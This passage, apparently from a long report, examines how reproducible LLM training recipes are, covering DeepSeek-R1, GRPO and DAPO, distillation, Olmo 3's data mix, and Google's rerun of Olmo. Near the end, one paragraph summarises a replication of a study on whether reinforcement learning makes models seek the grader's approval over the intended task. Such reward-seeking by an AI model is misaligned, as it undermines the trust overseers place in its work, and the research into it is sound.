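The description of the data is a little longer, but the data is no easier to reproduce. The description lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents without their proportions, and mentions a filter against automatically generated pages without explaining how it works. DeepSeek also built the new data set on top of V3's, so outsiders would have to reconstruct V3's first. Its engineers have written software that gives bit-for-bit identical results when they repeat part of a run. This helps them find the causes of spikes, but outsiders can't repeat the run because they don't have the data.

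Other developers of open-weight models also disclose unevenly. Moonshot AI published QK-Clip, its remedy for large attention scores. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Developers of fully open models disclose more, and Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its data and training code.

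### The closed laboratories

Even V4's report is far more informative than what closed companies publish about training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data, and then with human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the data set and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The refusal was notable at the time because OpenAI had described GPT-3 in some detail.

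Closed companies now release long documents with their models, often called system cards, but these mostly report tests of the models' abilities and risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies tend to disclose such tests, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Some had stopped publishing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half, between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index.

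Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) presents an index from December 2025 that covers older models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4. But disclosure of training compute is still an issue. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the leading companies already know how much compute they used for each model and could publish the figures immediately. Meta published its figures for Llama 3.

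The index's total scores are a poor guide to how much an outsider could reproduce. Judging by the published averages, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a mean score of about 40, ten points higher than that of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. But an engineer can learn much more about training from DeepSeek's reports than from OpenAI's. Only 34 of the 100 questions concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. A company can also earn points for disclosing its whistleblower policy, which is useful to the public but doesn't help anyone train a model.

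## DeepSeek-R1: the attempts to repeat a reported result

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had offered such a model, o1, since September 2024 but had not explained how it was trained. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, but kept the training code and most of the data private. Several teams then tried to repeat the results, so R1 is a good test of how much a partial description helps outsiders reproduce a result.

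### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek used RLVR, the form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. The name comes from Tülu 3, a post-training project that Ai2 finished in autumn 2024, as its organiser Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. For a maths problem, DeepSeek's software gave a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

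The algorithm that turns these rewards into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the software compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

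Aᵢ is called the answer's advantage. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four answers are right, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the rarer outcome has the stronger effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

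The software makes several updates from one large batch of answers, so the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. To limit this, GRPO computes a ratio for each token:

ρ = token's probability now / token's probability when the model wrote the answer

Training then tries to increase the smaller of these two quantities:

ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The "clip" function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20 percent brings no further credit. GRPO also includes a penalty, called the KL term, for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

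An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will get. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers, which saves memory. Guo and colleagues found that PPO could do almost as well, but only after they raised a setting called λ from 0.95, the default in most public PPO code, to 1.

### What DeepSeek disclosed and when

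DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, over 10,400 updates and about 5.3 million sampled answers. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the team started with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples. It then trained the base model on these and about 200,000 other examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

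The January paper explained the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the stages, but gave few settings and little detail about the training problems. DeepSeek filled in many of these gaps around the time *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. The expanded text gives learning rates, batch sizes and the number of problems in each field, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 from programming contests. According to this text, R1's additional training took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. These figures exclude DeepSeek-V3 and the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model.

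Even the longer version would not let anyone rerun the training, because the full set of problems is still missing. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. R1-Zero's updates used 332,800 questions, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 distinct questions, but they list only about 80,000 reasoning problems. R1-Zero may have been trained on a different set from the one they list.

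### From 30 points to 50

Few outsiders could afford to train a model as large as R1. But DeepSeek had also tried its method on Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong set out to match this. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, ran plain GRPO on the same Qwen model, they got only 30. They then made four changes, the first of them in two parts, and passed DeepSeek's score with half as many updates:

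| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that exceed the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Add a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Skip questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 |

The length limit was the first problem. The software cut off any answer that reached the limit and marked it wrong, even if the reasoning had been sound until then. Yu and colleagues first left these answers out of training. Later they added a penalty that grew from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens lost half a point.

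The model's answers to a question also became nearly identical early in training, so it stopped discovering new approaches. The team blamed the upper limit on ρ. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before further increases stop counting toward the training objective. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower limit unchanged. Because the increases compound, an unlikely token would be about 12 times as likely after ten rounds at the new limit, compared with about 6 times at the old one.

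Plain GRPO also averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers and got too small a penalty for long stretches of gibberish. The team instead gave every token in the batch the same weight. This added only one point, but it made training more stable.

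The last change, dynamic sampling, removes groups whose advantages are all zero. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, so less of each batch is useful for training. The software discards these questions, along with those the model always gets wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

The table is only a rough guide to how much each change matters, since adding the changes in a different order could have given different gains. AIME 2024 also has just 30 problems, so steps of one or two points could be chance, even though the team averaged 32 attempts at each problem. The total gain of 20 points is much too large to be chance. The original gap of 17 points may not have come from the algorithm alone, because ByteDance's team used its own training problems and a shorter length limit than DeepSeek.

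DeepSeek could easily have written down at least one of the missing details. According to the expanded paper, its engineers set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, 50 times the usual value, because a low limit made the model worse. The paper's list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large limit. DeepSeek does not give ε for its Qwen run, but including R1's value in the January paper would probably have pointed other teams to the problem. This supports the economists' view that much supposedly tacit knowledge has simply not been published.

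Yu and colleagues released their code and 17,000 maths problems, so later teams did not have to repeat the search. They had also made the answers easier to check. Where the answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, they had a language model rewrite the question to ask for 11 + 2 + 6, because software compares whole numbers more reliably than formulas. But this was an experienced team, not beginners following a published recipe. The paper lists 37 contributors, about half of whom worked on infrastructure, and ByteDance is one of the world's largest technology companies.

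### Other attempts

It took much less time to show that the idea worked. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley working on a project called TinyZero had used similar reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model a number puzzle for less than $30.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project of the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, released code in February 2025. Yu and colleagues cite it among the attempts that had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results, but by the end of March its developers had reported a score of 48.1 on AIME 2024 with the same Qwen model. They used PPO instead of GRPO and set λ to 1, a value they found through their own experiments and that DeepSeek later recommended in its expanded paper.

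Hugging Face announced Open-R1 about a week after R1's release. The project planned to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models first, then the reinforcement learning, and finally the whole pipeline. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and DeepSeek had used R1's 800,000 examples to distill six smaller models. In late May 2025 Hugging Face declared the first step complete, having published 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

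The idea spread within days, but experienced teams needed about two months to match DeepSeek's score with a 32-billion-parameter model. None of these projects repeated R1-Zero's 77.9 percent with a model of the original size. Their reliance on Qwen is another weakness, because later research found signs of test questions in the Qwen models' training data, especially in mathematics, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. DeepSeek's score of 47 also came from a Qwen model, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the same method might achieve less on another base model.

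### Learning from stronger models

For a small model, distilling R1 worked better than repeating its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 47 with reinforcement learning alone. Many developers therefore chose distillation. Ai2 released Olmo 3, a fully open model family, in November 2025, and the recipes for both main versions used distillation from a mixture of open and closed models. For the preference stage, Ai2 used Qwen3-32B to write the better answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the worse ones. Interconnects reports that Olmo 3's reasoning models came within one or two points of Qwen3 models of similar size.

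Ai2 also used ideas from DAPO in its reinforcement learning, good evidence that ByteDance's disclosures were useful. But Ai2's recipe, like Instella's, depends on models with unpublished training data. Outsiders can rerun the recipe with Ai2's published files, but to extend it to new skills they would need a model that already had those skills. Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such text deliberately.

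By 2026 leading developers of open-weight models had moved to a more demanding form of distillation. In the ordinary form, a student model learns from text that a teacher has written. When people use the student, however, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token, which reduces this mismatch, as *Latent-MOPD* (2026) explains. A typical score is

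log(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the score is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. A teacher can therefore single out a wrong step, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so one wrong step counts against the whole answer.

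Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses a separate teacher for each skill. Developers first copy a model and use reinforcement learning to train each copy in one skill, such as mathematics or programming. They then train a single student on questions from every field, and the teacher for each field scores the student's answers. This helps because training one skill can damage another. *UI-MOPD* (2026) gives the example of maths training that shortens a model's reasoning and makes its writing worse.

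The Chinese company Xiaomi described the method in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) in January. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, *MOPD* (2026) found that the student closed 91 to 95 percent of the gap between itself and its teachers in every field. Other companies soon adopted the method, including the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026). By July the Korean company Upstage had merged twelve specialists into one 250-billion-parameter model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training signal as "trivial to write down and expensive to serve". For instance, simply swapping the teachers in and out of the training chips makes the student wait at every step.

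Published reports helped this method spread, but mainly among organisations with many chips. A smaller developer can't simply use a closed frontier model as the teacher, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities for individual tokens, and in the *MOPD* experiments, training was stable only when the teachers and student came from the same original model. Developers therefore have to train their own specialist teachers, which requires suitable problems in every field.

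### The shortage of public tasks

Such problems are scarce outside mathematics. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) contrasts them with pre-training text, which people had already put on the web for other reasons. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. Each task requires a starting situation, a goal, tools and automatic grading, and people rarely record all four in ordinary work.

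Software is the main exception, but even there most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 public projects. Only 11,407 had both a clear goal and a test, and about 80 percent of those would not run properly, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of them, and they flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of these were faulty too. Hall concludes that making tasks is closer to manufacturing than to cleaning up web text.

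Companies with money can buy environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, according to a September 2025 report cited by Barber and Denain in a newsletter published by Epoch AI. The start-up Prime Intellect has opened a public hub for sharing environments, as The Decoder reports in *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. In June 2026 Nvidia, Hugging Face and several other organisations agreed to coordinate OpenEnv, a shared tool for building them, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). Common tools make environments easier to exchange, but somebody still has to write and check the tasks.

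### Is open post-training catching up?

Marin's engineers ran into this shortage with Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, writes that public software for reinforcement learning was also immature compared with frontier companies' software. Other new laboratories had worked around these problems by buying private data and building private software. Marin's team instead extended two public frameworks and released the results.

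The team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. The released model descends from 14 of them, through demonstrations, RLVR, preference training and merging. Most versions got worse on at least some benchmarks. A public map records the data, code and design decisions for each version, including the failed attempts, so an outsider can learn far more about those than from DeepSeek's paper. Researchers from Berkeley and the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany also worked on the model, and were the first people outside Open Athena and Stanford to contribute substantially to Marin.

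Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That estimate covers the whole model, so some of the lag may come from pre-training. Snowball is presumably further behind the best closed models. On Marin's benchmarks, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS had 8.93 (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error.

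In June 2026, on leaving Ai2, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and were falling further back. He mentioned on-policy distillation and training for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) as areas where other laboratories were improving fast. He gave no measurements, but he had worked on Ai2's post-training for more than two years and followed other developers' releases closely. Olmo 3's reasoning models nearly matched Qwen3 models that were about seven months old, a smaller lag than Feuer estimated for Snowball eleven months later. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the models differ in size and the teams used different tests.

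*M3OPD-Reasoner* (November 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It set out an open recipe for multi-teacher distillation, the newest method in Lambert's complaint, within ten months of Xiaomi's report. The recipe handles images as well as text and is built on verl, the same public framework that ByteDance's team had used for DAPO.

Small companies can also make progress in training agents. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes 18 days of reinforcement learning on 144 Nvidia H200 chips with only 1,200 tasks. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of long computer tasks, rose from 5.6 to 12 percent. The run took about 62,000 chip-hours, or roughly $124,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. But RadixArk started from Qwen3.8-27B, so its result is better evidence that outsiders can improve an open-weight model than that they can build an equally good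 one from public material.

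## Olmo 3: a fully open release and Google's rerun of it

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the data, code and settings for every stage of training, so outsiders can repeat the process from the beginning. Most of the teams that tried to repeat DeepSeek-R1's results started from a model whose training data was private. In September 2026, Google engineers reported that they had rerun the first two stages for the smaller Olmo 3 model on different software and chips, and had matched the original. This is the most direct test so far of whether a published training recipe is complete.

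### What Ai2 released

Ai2 had also released its previous family, OLMo 2, with its data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the three models in that family, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and both use all their parameters for every token.

For each stage, Ai2 published both the text it trained on and the larger pool it chose that text from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.3 trillion, and a mid-training mix of 100 billion from a pool of 2.2 trillion. A third stage, long-context extension, used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one to teach them to handle texts of up to 65,536 tokens. Ai2 also released small samples of the first two mixes for people with less computing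 power, along with the demonstrations, preference data and problems it used in post-training.

The release includes the programs that clean the text, remove duplicates, train the models and test them. It also includes settings such as learning rates, batch sizes, the limit on gradients and the division of work among chips. For the main 32-billion-parameter run, Ai2 kept 16 copies of the model and sharded each one across 64 chips. Outsiders can also download checkpoints from throughout training and compare their own loss curves with Ai2's public logs.

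The technical report gives the price of some of the data work. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Renting computers for the filtering cost about $11,300, so a small organisation could afford this step if it knew which filters to use.

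Because the data is public, readers can also look for leaked test questions. Ettinger and colleagues searched the mid-training data themselves and found that public collections from other developers contained entire test sets. Removing the leaked questions lowered the model's scores on some benchmarks but raised its score on GSM8K. The team focused on the later stages of training and did not clean the main pre-training mix in the same way, so some test questions may remain there.

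### How small experiments chose the data

Meta also used small models to choose Llama 3's data, but it published only the shares of four broad categories, while Ai2 published its method along with the result.

Ai2 sorted web pages into 24 topics. To decide how much of each to use, it trained a "swarm" of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens each, giving every model a different random mix of topics. Its rule of thumb was five models per topic, or about 120 in total. By the simple formula, training that many would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model's main run.

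Models this small do little better than chance on many benchmarks, so their scores can't show which mix is best. The team therefore measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

If the correct answer is 10 bytes long, a model that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 1 bit per byte, and a model that gives it 1 in 32 scores 0.5. Lower is better. The score can improve gradually long before a model starts answering correctly.

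For each task, the team fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the proportions of the mix. It then searched for the proportions with the lowest predicted average. The search also had to respect the supply of text, since a model learns less and less from repeated documents. Ai2 set a limit of roughly four to seven copies. The final mix used some sources only in part and repeated others several times:

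| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers with their original formulas | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

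The team also rated the quality of web pages. Within each topic it discarded the worst 40 percent and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

The team tested the new topic mix by training models with 1 billion parameters. Compared with the natural proportions of the web, the new mix lowered bits per byte by 0.056 on average. It did worse on 13 of 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. Most of the change came from using much more text about science, mathematics and software.

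Ai2's team still had to use some judgement. Its own web data wasn't ready when the experiments began, so the team chose the topic proportions using an older public collection and expected them to suit the new one. When the academic PDFs arrived, the team froze those proportions and tested only how to add the new material. This saved computing power, but the team may have missed a better overall mix. Other developers now use similar methods. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes just over 1,000 small runs that Marin's team used to choose the data for a large model.

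For mid-training, Ai2 used a test that needed more computation, which it calls a microanneal. It continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion from the web. It usually compared the result with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text instead. For mathematics alone, it considered 25 sources, ran 80 of these tests and kept five. If every test used 10 billion tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters, the 80 tests took about 13 percent as much computation as that model's main run.

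In these tests, one new source, Reddit discussions that a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions, raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the GSM8K score from 22.4 to 21.2. Because of such trade-offs, the team also tested complete mixes of 100 billion tokens, in five major rounds.

Ai2 tried including in the training data the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's in a chat. The GSM8K score dropped from 49 to 0, mainly because the model began to put the markers in its answers and the grading software could no longer read them. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46. Knowing about this failed experiment could save another team a good deal of confusion, because the final data has no markers and nothing in it explains why.

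### What it cost and how it compared with Qwen 3

Pre-training the larger model took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a third as much as DeepSeek-V3. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model. Using their cluster of 1,024 H100s for that long would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the published training speeds, pre-training would have taken about 80 percent of the time it actually took. Crashes probably account for some of the difference, and the team may also have made the software faster during the run.

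After the release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, according to its announcement. That adds about $226,000 at the same price per chip-hour. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, up from 72.5.

The natural comparison is with Qwen 3, Alibaba's open-weight family from earlier in 2025, which used about six times as many training tokens. In Ai2's tests, Olmo 3.1 Think beat the original Qwen 3 model of the same size on 7 of 16 benchmarks. It beat a newer version that also handles images, Qwen 3 VL, on only five. These are some of the scores:

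| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 |

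These scores partly reflect post-training, in which Ai2 trained Olmo on the outputs of other models, including Qwen 3. The gap was wider before post-training. Olmo's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 54.7 in mathematics and 30.7 in programming, while Qwen 3's slightly larger 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 67.2 and 46.1. Interconnects points out that Alibaba never released its 32-billion-parameter base model, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison at that size. Ai2's published pre-training recipe was therefore good, but probably well behind Alibaba's private one, at least in mathematics and programming.

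### What is still missing

Even Ai2's release is incomplete. The published data mixes are reconstructions of what the team sampled during training, not exact copies. They contain all the tokens the models trained on, so the difference is probably minor, but it could prevent an exact rerun.

A more important gap is that Ai2 made some of the synthetic data with closed models. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the Reddit-based questions, which made up 5.9 percent of the mid-training mix, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write some of the reasoning examples. Outsiders can reuse the published files, but to make more data in exactly the same way, they would need OpenAI to keep offering those models.

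The $2.75 million also excludes most of the research. Ettinger and colleagues say they developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one. Their figure covers only the work on the larger model. They discuss many experiments but don't report how much computing power these used in total, and they show results for only three of the five rounds of mid-training tests.

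The release doesn't include everything the team learned. Interconnects mentions more than 60 authors and extensive work on every stage of the reasoning models' post-training, then adds "ask me IRL about more war stories". This is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since outsiders have to know whom to ask for it.

### How Google reran the recipe

Amirkhanyan and colleagues at Google wanted to find out whether the company's training framework, MaxText, could reproduce a model that someone else had trained with PyTorch on Nvidia chips. They chose the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 because Ai2 had published a complete recipe and a reference run to compare with.

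They first rewrote the model's architecture for MaxText. They then converted Ai2's "step-0" checkpoint, which contains the random parameters from before training began, so that both runs would start from the same point. To check the conversion, they gave the original and the copy the same text and compared their predictions. The two agreed on the most likely next token 98.75 percent of the time. The engineers also measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

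KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities the two versions give to the same token, and the sum is over all possible tokens. The result was about 0.0015, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53 percent of the time. Amirkhanyan and colleagues attribute the gap to the small numerical differences that always arise between frameworks.

Next, they had to feed the data to the model the same way Ai2 had. Their software joins the documents, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into pieces of 8,192 tokens. It shuffles the pieces using a fixed random seed and ignores the loss on pieces with too much repetition. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a public guide to this software, explains that the seed and the step number determine which text comes next. The software can therefore resume an interrupted run in the right place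 without having saved its position in the data.

The first stage then ran for 1.41 million steps, or about 5.93 trillion tokens. Google departed from Ai2's procedure by using the reconstructed data mix and by lowering the learning rate along a single smooth curve, whereas Ai2 had stretched the second half of its curve to cover extra data. The loss still followed Ai2's published loss curve throughout and ended at the same level.

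The run also continued despite changes in hardware. At about step 1.05 million, the team lost three quarters of its chips and continued on the rest without changing the recipe. The team ran the mid-training stage on an older kind of TPU, and when a machine failed, the restarted run repeated 127 steps and logged exactly the same loss at each one. Google's first stage reached 44.5 percent of its chips' peak speed, close to the 43 percent Ai2 reports for its own run on Nvidia chips.

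### A bug that made the copy look better

At one point Google's model had a lower loss than Ai2's because a bug in the data loader, the program that supplies text during training, had let the model memorise some of its training text. The engineers tested the model on text held out of the training data and found that the advantage wasn't real.

A loader that supplies some passages too often would have this effect. The model gets better at predicting those passages, which lowers the training loss, but not at predicting anything else. People comparing loss curves will miss such a mistake if they look only for signs that the copy is worse. After the engineers fixed the bug, the two models matched on held-out measures as well as on training loss.

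Outsiders who follow a published loss curve should therefore be suspicious if their own run does unexpectedly well. Ai2's release includes evaluation tools that make such a run easy to check, but an inexperienced team might not think to use them.

Google's engineers also checked whether their success depended on having Ai2's starting parameters. They trained a second model from their own random starting parameters for about 50,000 steps, or 3.5 percent of the full run, and its loss stayed just below Ai2's. They describe this as a spot check, not a full replication. It is weaker evidence than the main run because it relies on training loss, which had already misled them once.

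### How much the rerun proves

The rerun is strong evidence that the recipe for these two stages is complete. Google's engineers rewrote the model and the data loader for another framework, so any hidden advantage in Ai2's PyTorch code, like the transformer in the TEA laser, would probably have shown up as a difference between the two models.

The rerun provides much less evidence about whether novices could do the same. Google engineers carried it out using Google's own framework and chips. Ai2's team is also among the listed authors, so the engineers could presumably ask them questions, much as Collins's physicists telephoned laboratories that had a working laser. The rerun therefore can't show whether the documents alone would have been enough.

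Google's rerun also covers only part of the training. By September 2026, Google had written recipes for long-context extension and post-training but had not run them. Post-training is harder to standardise. Ettinger and colleagues write that its theory is less developed and that they had to run each stage several times to find good settings.

The model was also small. Its first training stage took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute for Llama 3 405B. At the speed Ai2 reports for its own chips, a rerun would take about 214,000 chip-hours, which would cost $430,000 to rent. Many companies and some universities could pay that once, but few could afford several mistakes at full size. The model also has no separate experts, which avoids some of the hardest problems in dividing work among chips.

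Google's engineers showed that they could change the recipe as well as follow it. In a separate test, they replaced the model's 32 attention heads with 16 wider ones, which suit Google's chips better. Training ran 12.4 percent faster, and the loss matched the original for the 120 billion tokens they tried. This is better evidence of skill than an exact copy, but it only shows Google's skill. Outsiders benefit more from the code Google published afterwards. MaxText's guide reduces the data preparation to a few commands and lists common errors with their solutions, so the next team with access to TPUs should have a much easier time.

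Before Google's attempt to repeat Ai2's work, the Marin project tried to replicate an earlier OLMo model, using Ai2's data and an almost identical architecture. Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* charts the loss from that attempt. Marin later trained much larger models of its own.

### Research with Olmo's data and checkpoints

Most people who use Olmo's training material study how training produces particular behaviour instead of retraining the model, which would take far more computing power. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student, and his co-author traced Olmo's ability to reason about social situations back to its training text. They found that writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an unusually large influence on this ability. Researchers could not do this with Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, because they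 don't have those models' training text.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in the AI safety training course ARENA, tried to repeat a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. That study tested whether reinforcement learning makes models care about pleasing the grader rather than doing the intended task. The original researchers took checkpoints from different points in a model's reinforcement learning and trained each one on invented documents about what its grader liked and what others, such as users, liked. They then measured whose preferences the model followed.

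To repeat this, vigji needed versions of one model from before and after RLVR, and Ai2 had published both. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, but this is only weak evidence against the original finding, because the effect might still occur in models that have had more reinforcement learning. Still, a course participant could test a frontier company's claim on a model whose training is public, and publish the code and results for others to check.

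## Apertus and Nemotron: a public consortium and a chipmaker publish their training material

Ai2 publishes its training material because open research is its purpose, but other organisations have different reasons. In September 2025 a Swiss public consortium released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, with its data, code and checkpoints. Nvidia publishes much of the material behind its Nemotron models, and its competitor AMD does the same for its Instella family. Anyone can start from this material, much as the Swiss team started from other people's, but that team also had a national supercomputer and considerable expertise.

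### Training on a national supercomputer

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the Apertus project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, present openly documented public models as an alternative to depending on a few providers. They also want to develop the expertise to teach the next generation of engineers. Teaching is part of a university's job, so universities have less reason than a company to worry about losing an advantage by teaching rivals.

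The consortium used Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 of these chips. The run took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, which gives an MFU of about 31 percent by the simple formula.

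At that speed the run would take 59 days without interruption, but the team estimates that a repeat would take about 90. Renting 4,096 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost nearly $18 million. The consortium did not have to pay this because the supercomputing centre granted it the machine time.

### Rules for the training data

The Swiss team trained only on openly available data and tried to respect the wishes of website owners, who can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. Developers who follow these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so they keep pages whose owners object later. The Swiss team instead applied the January 2025 versions of the files to every crawl back to 2013 and deleted the blocked pages. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

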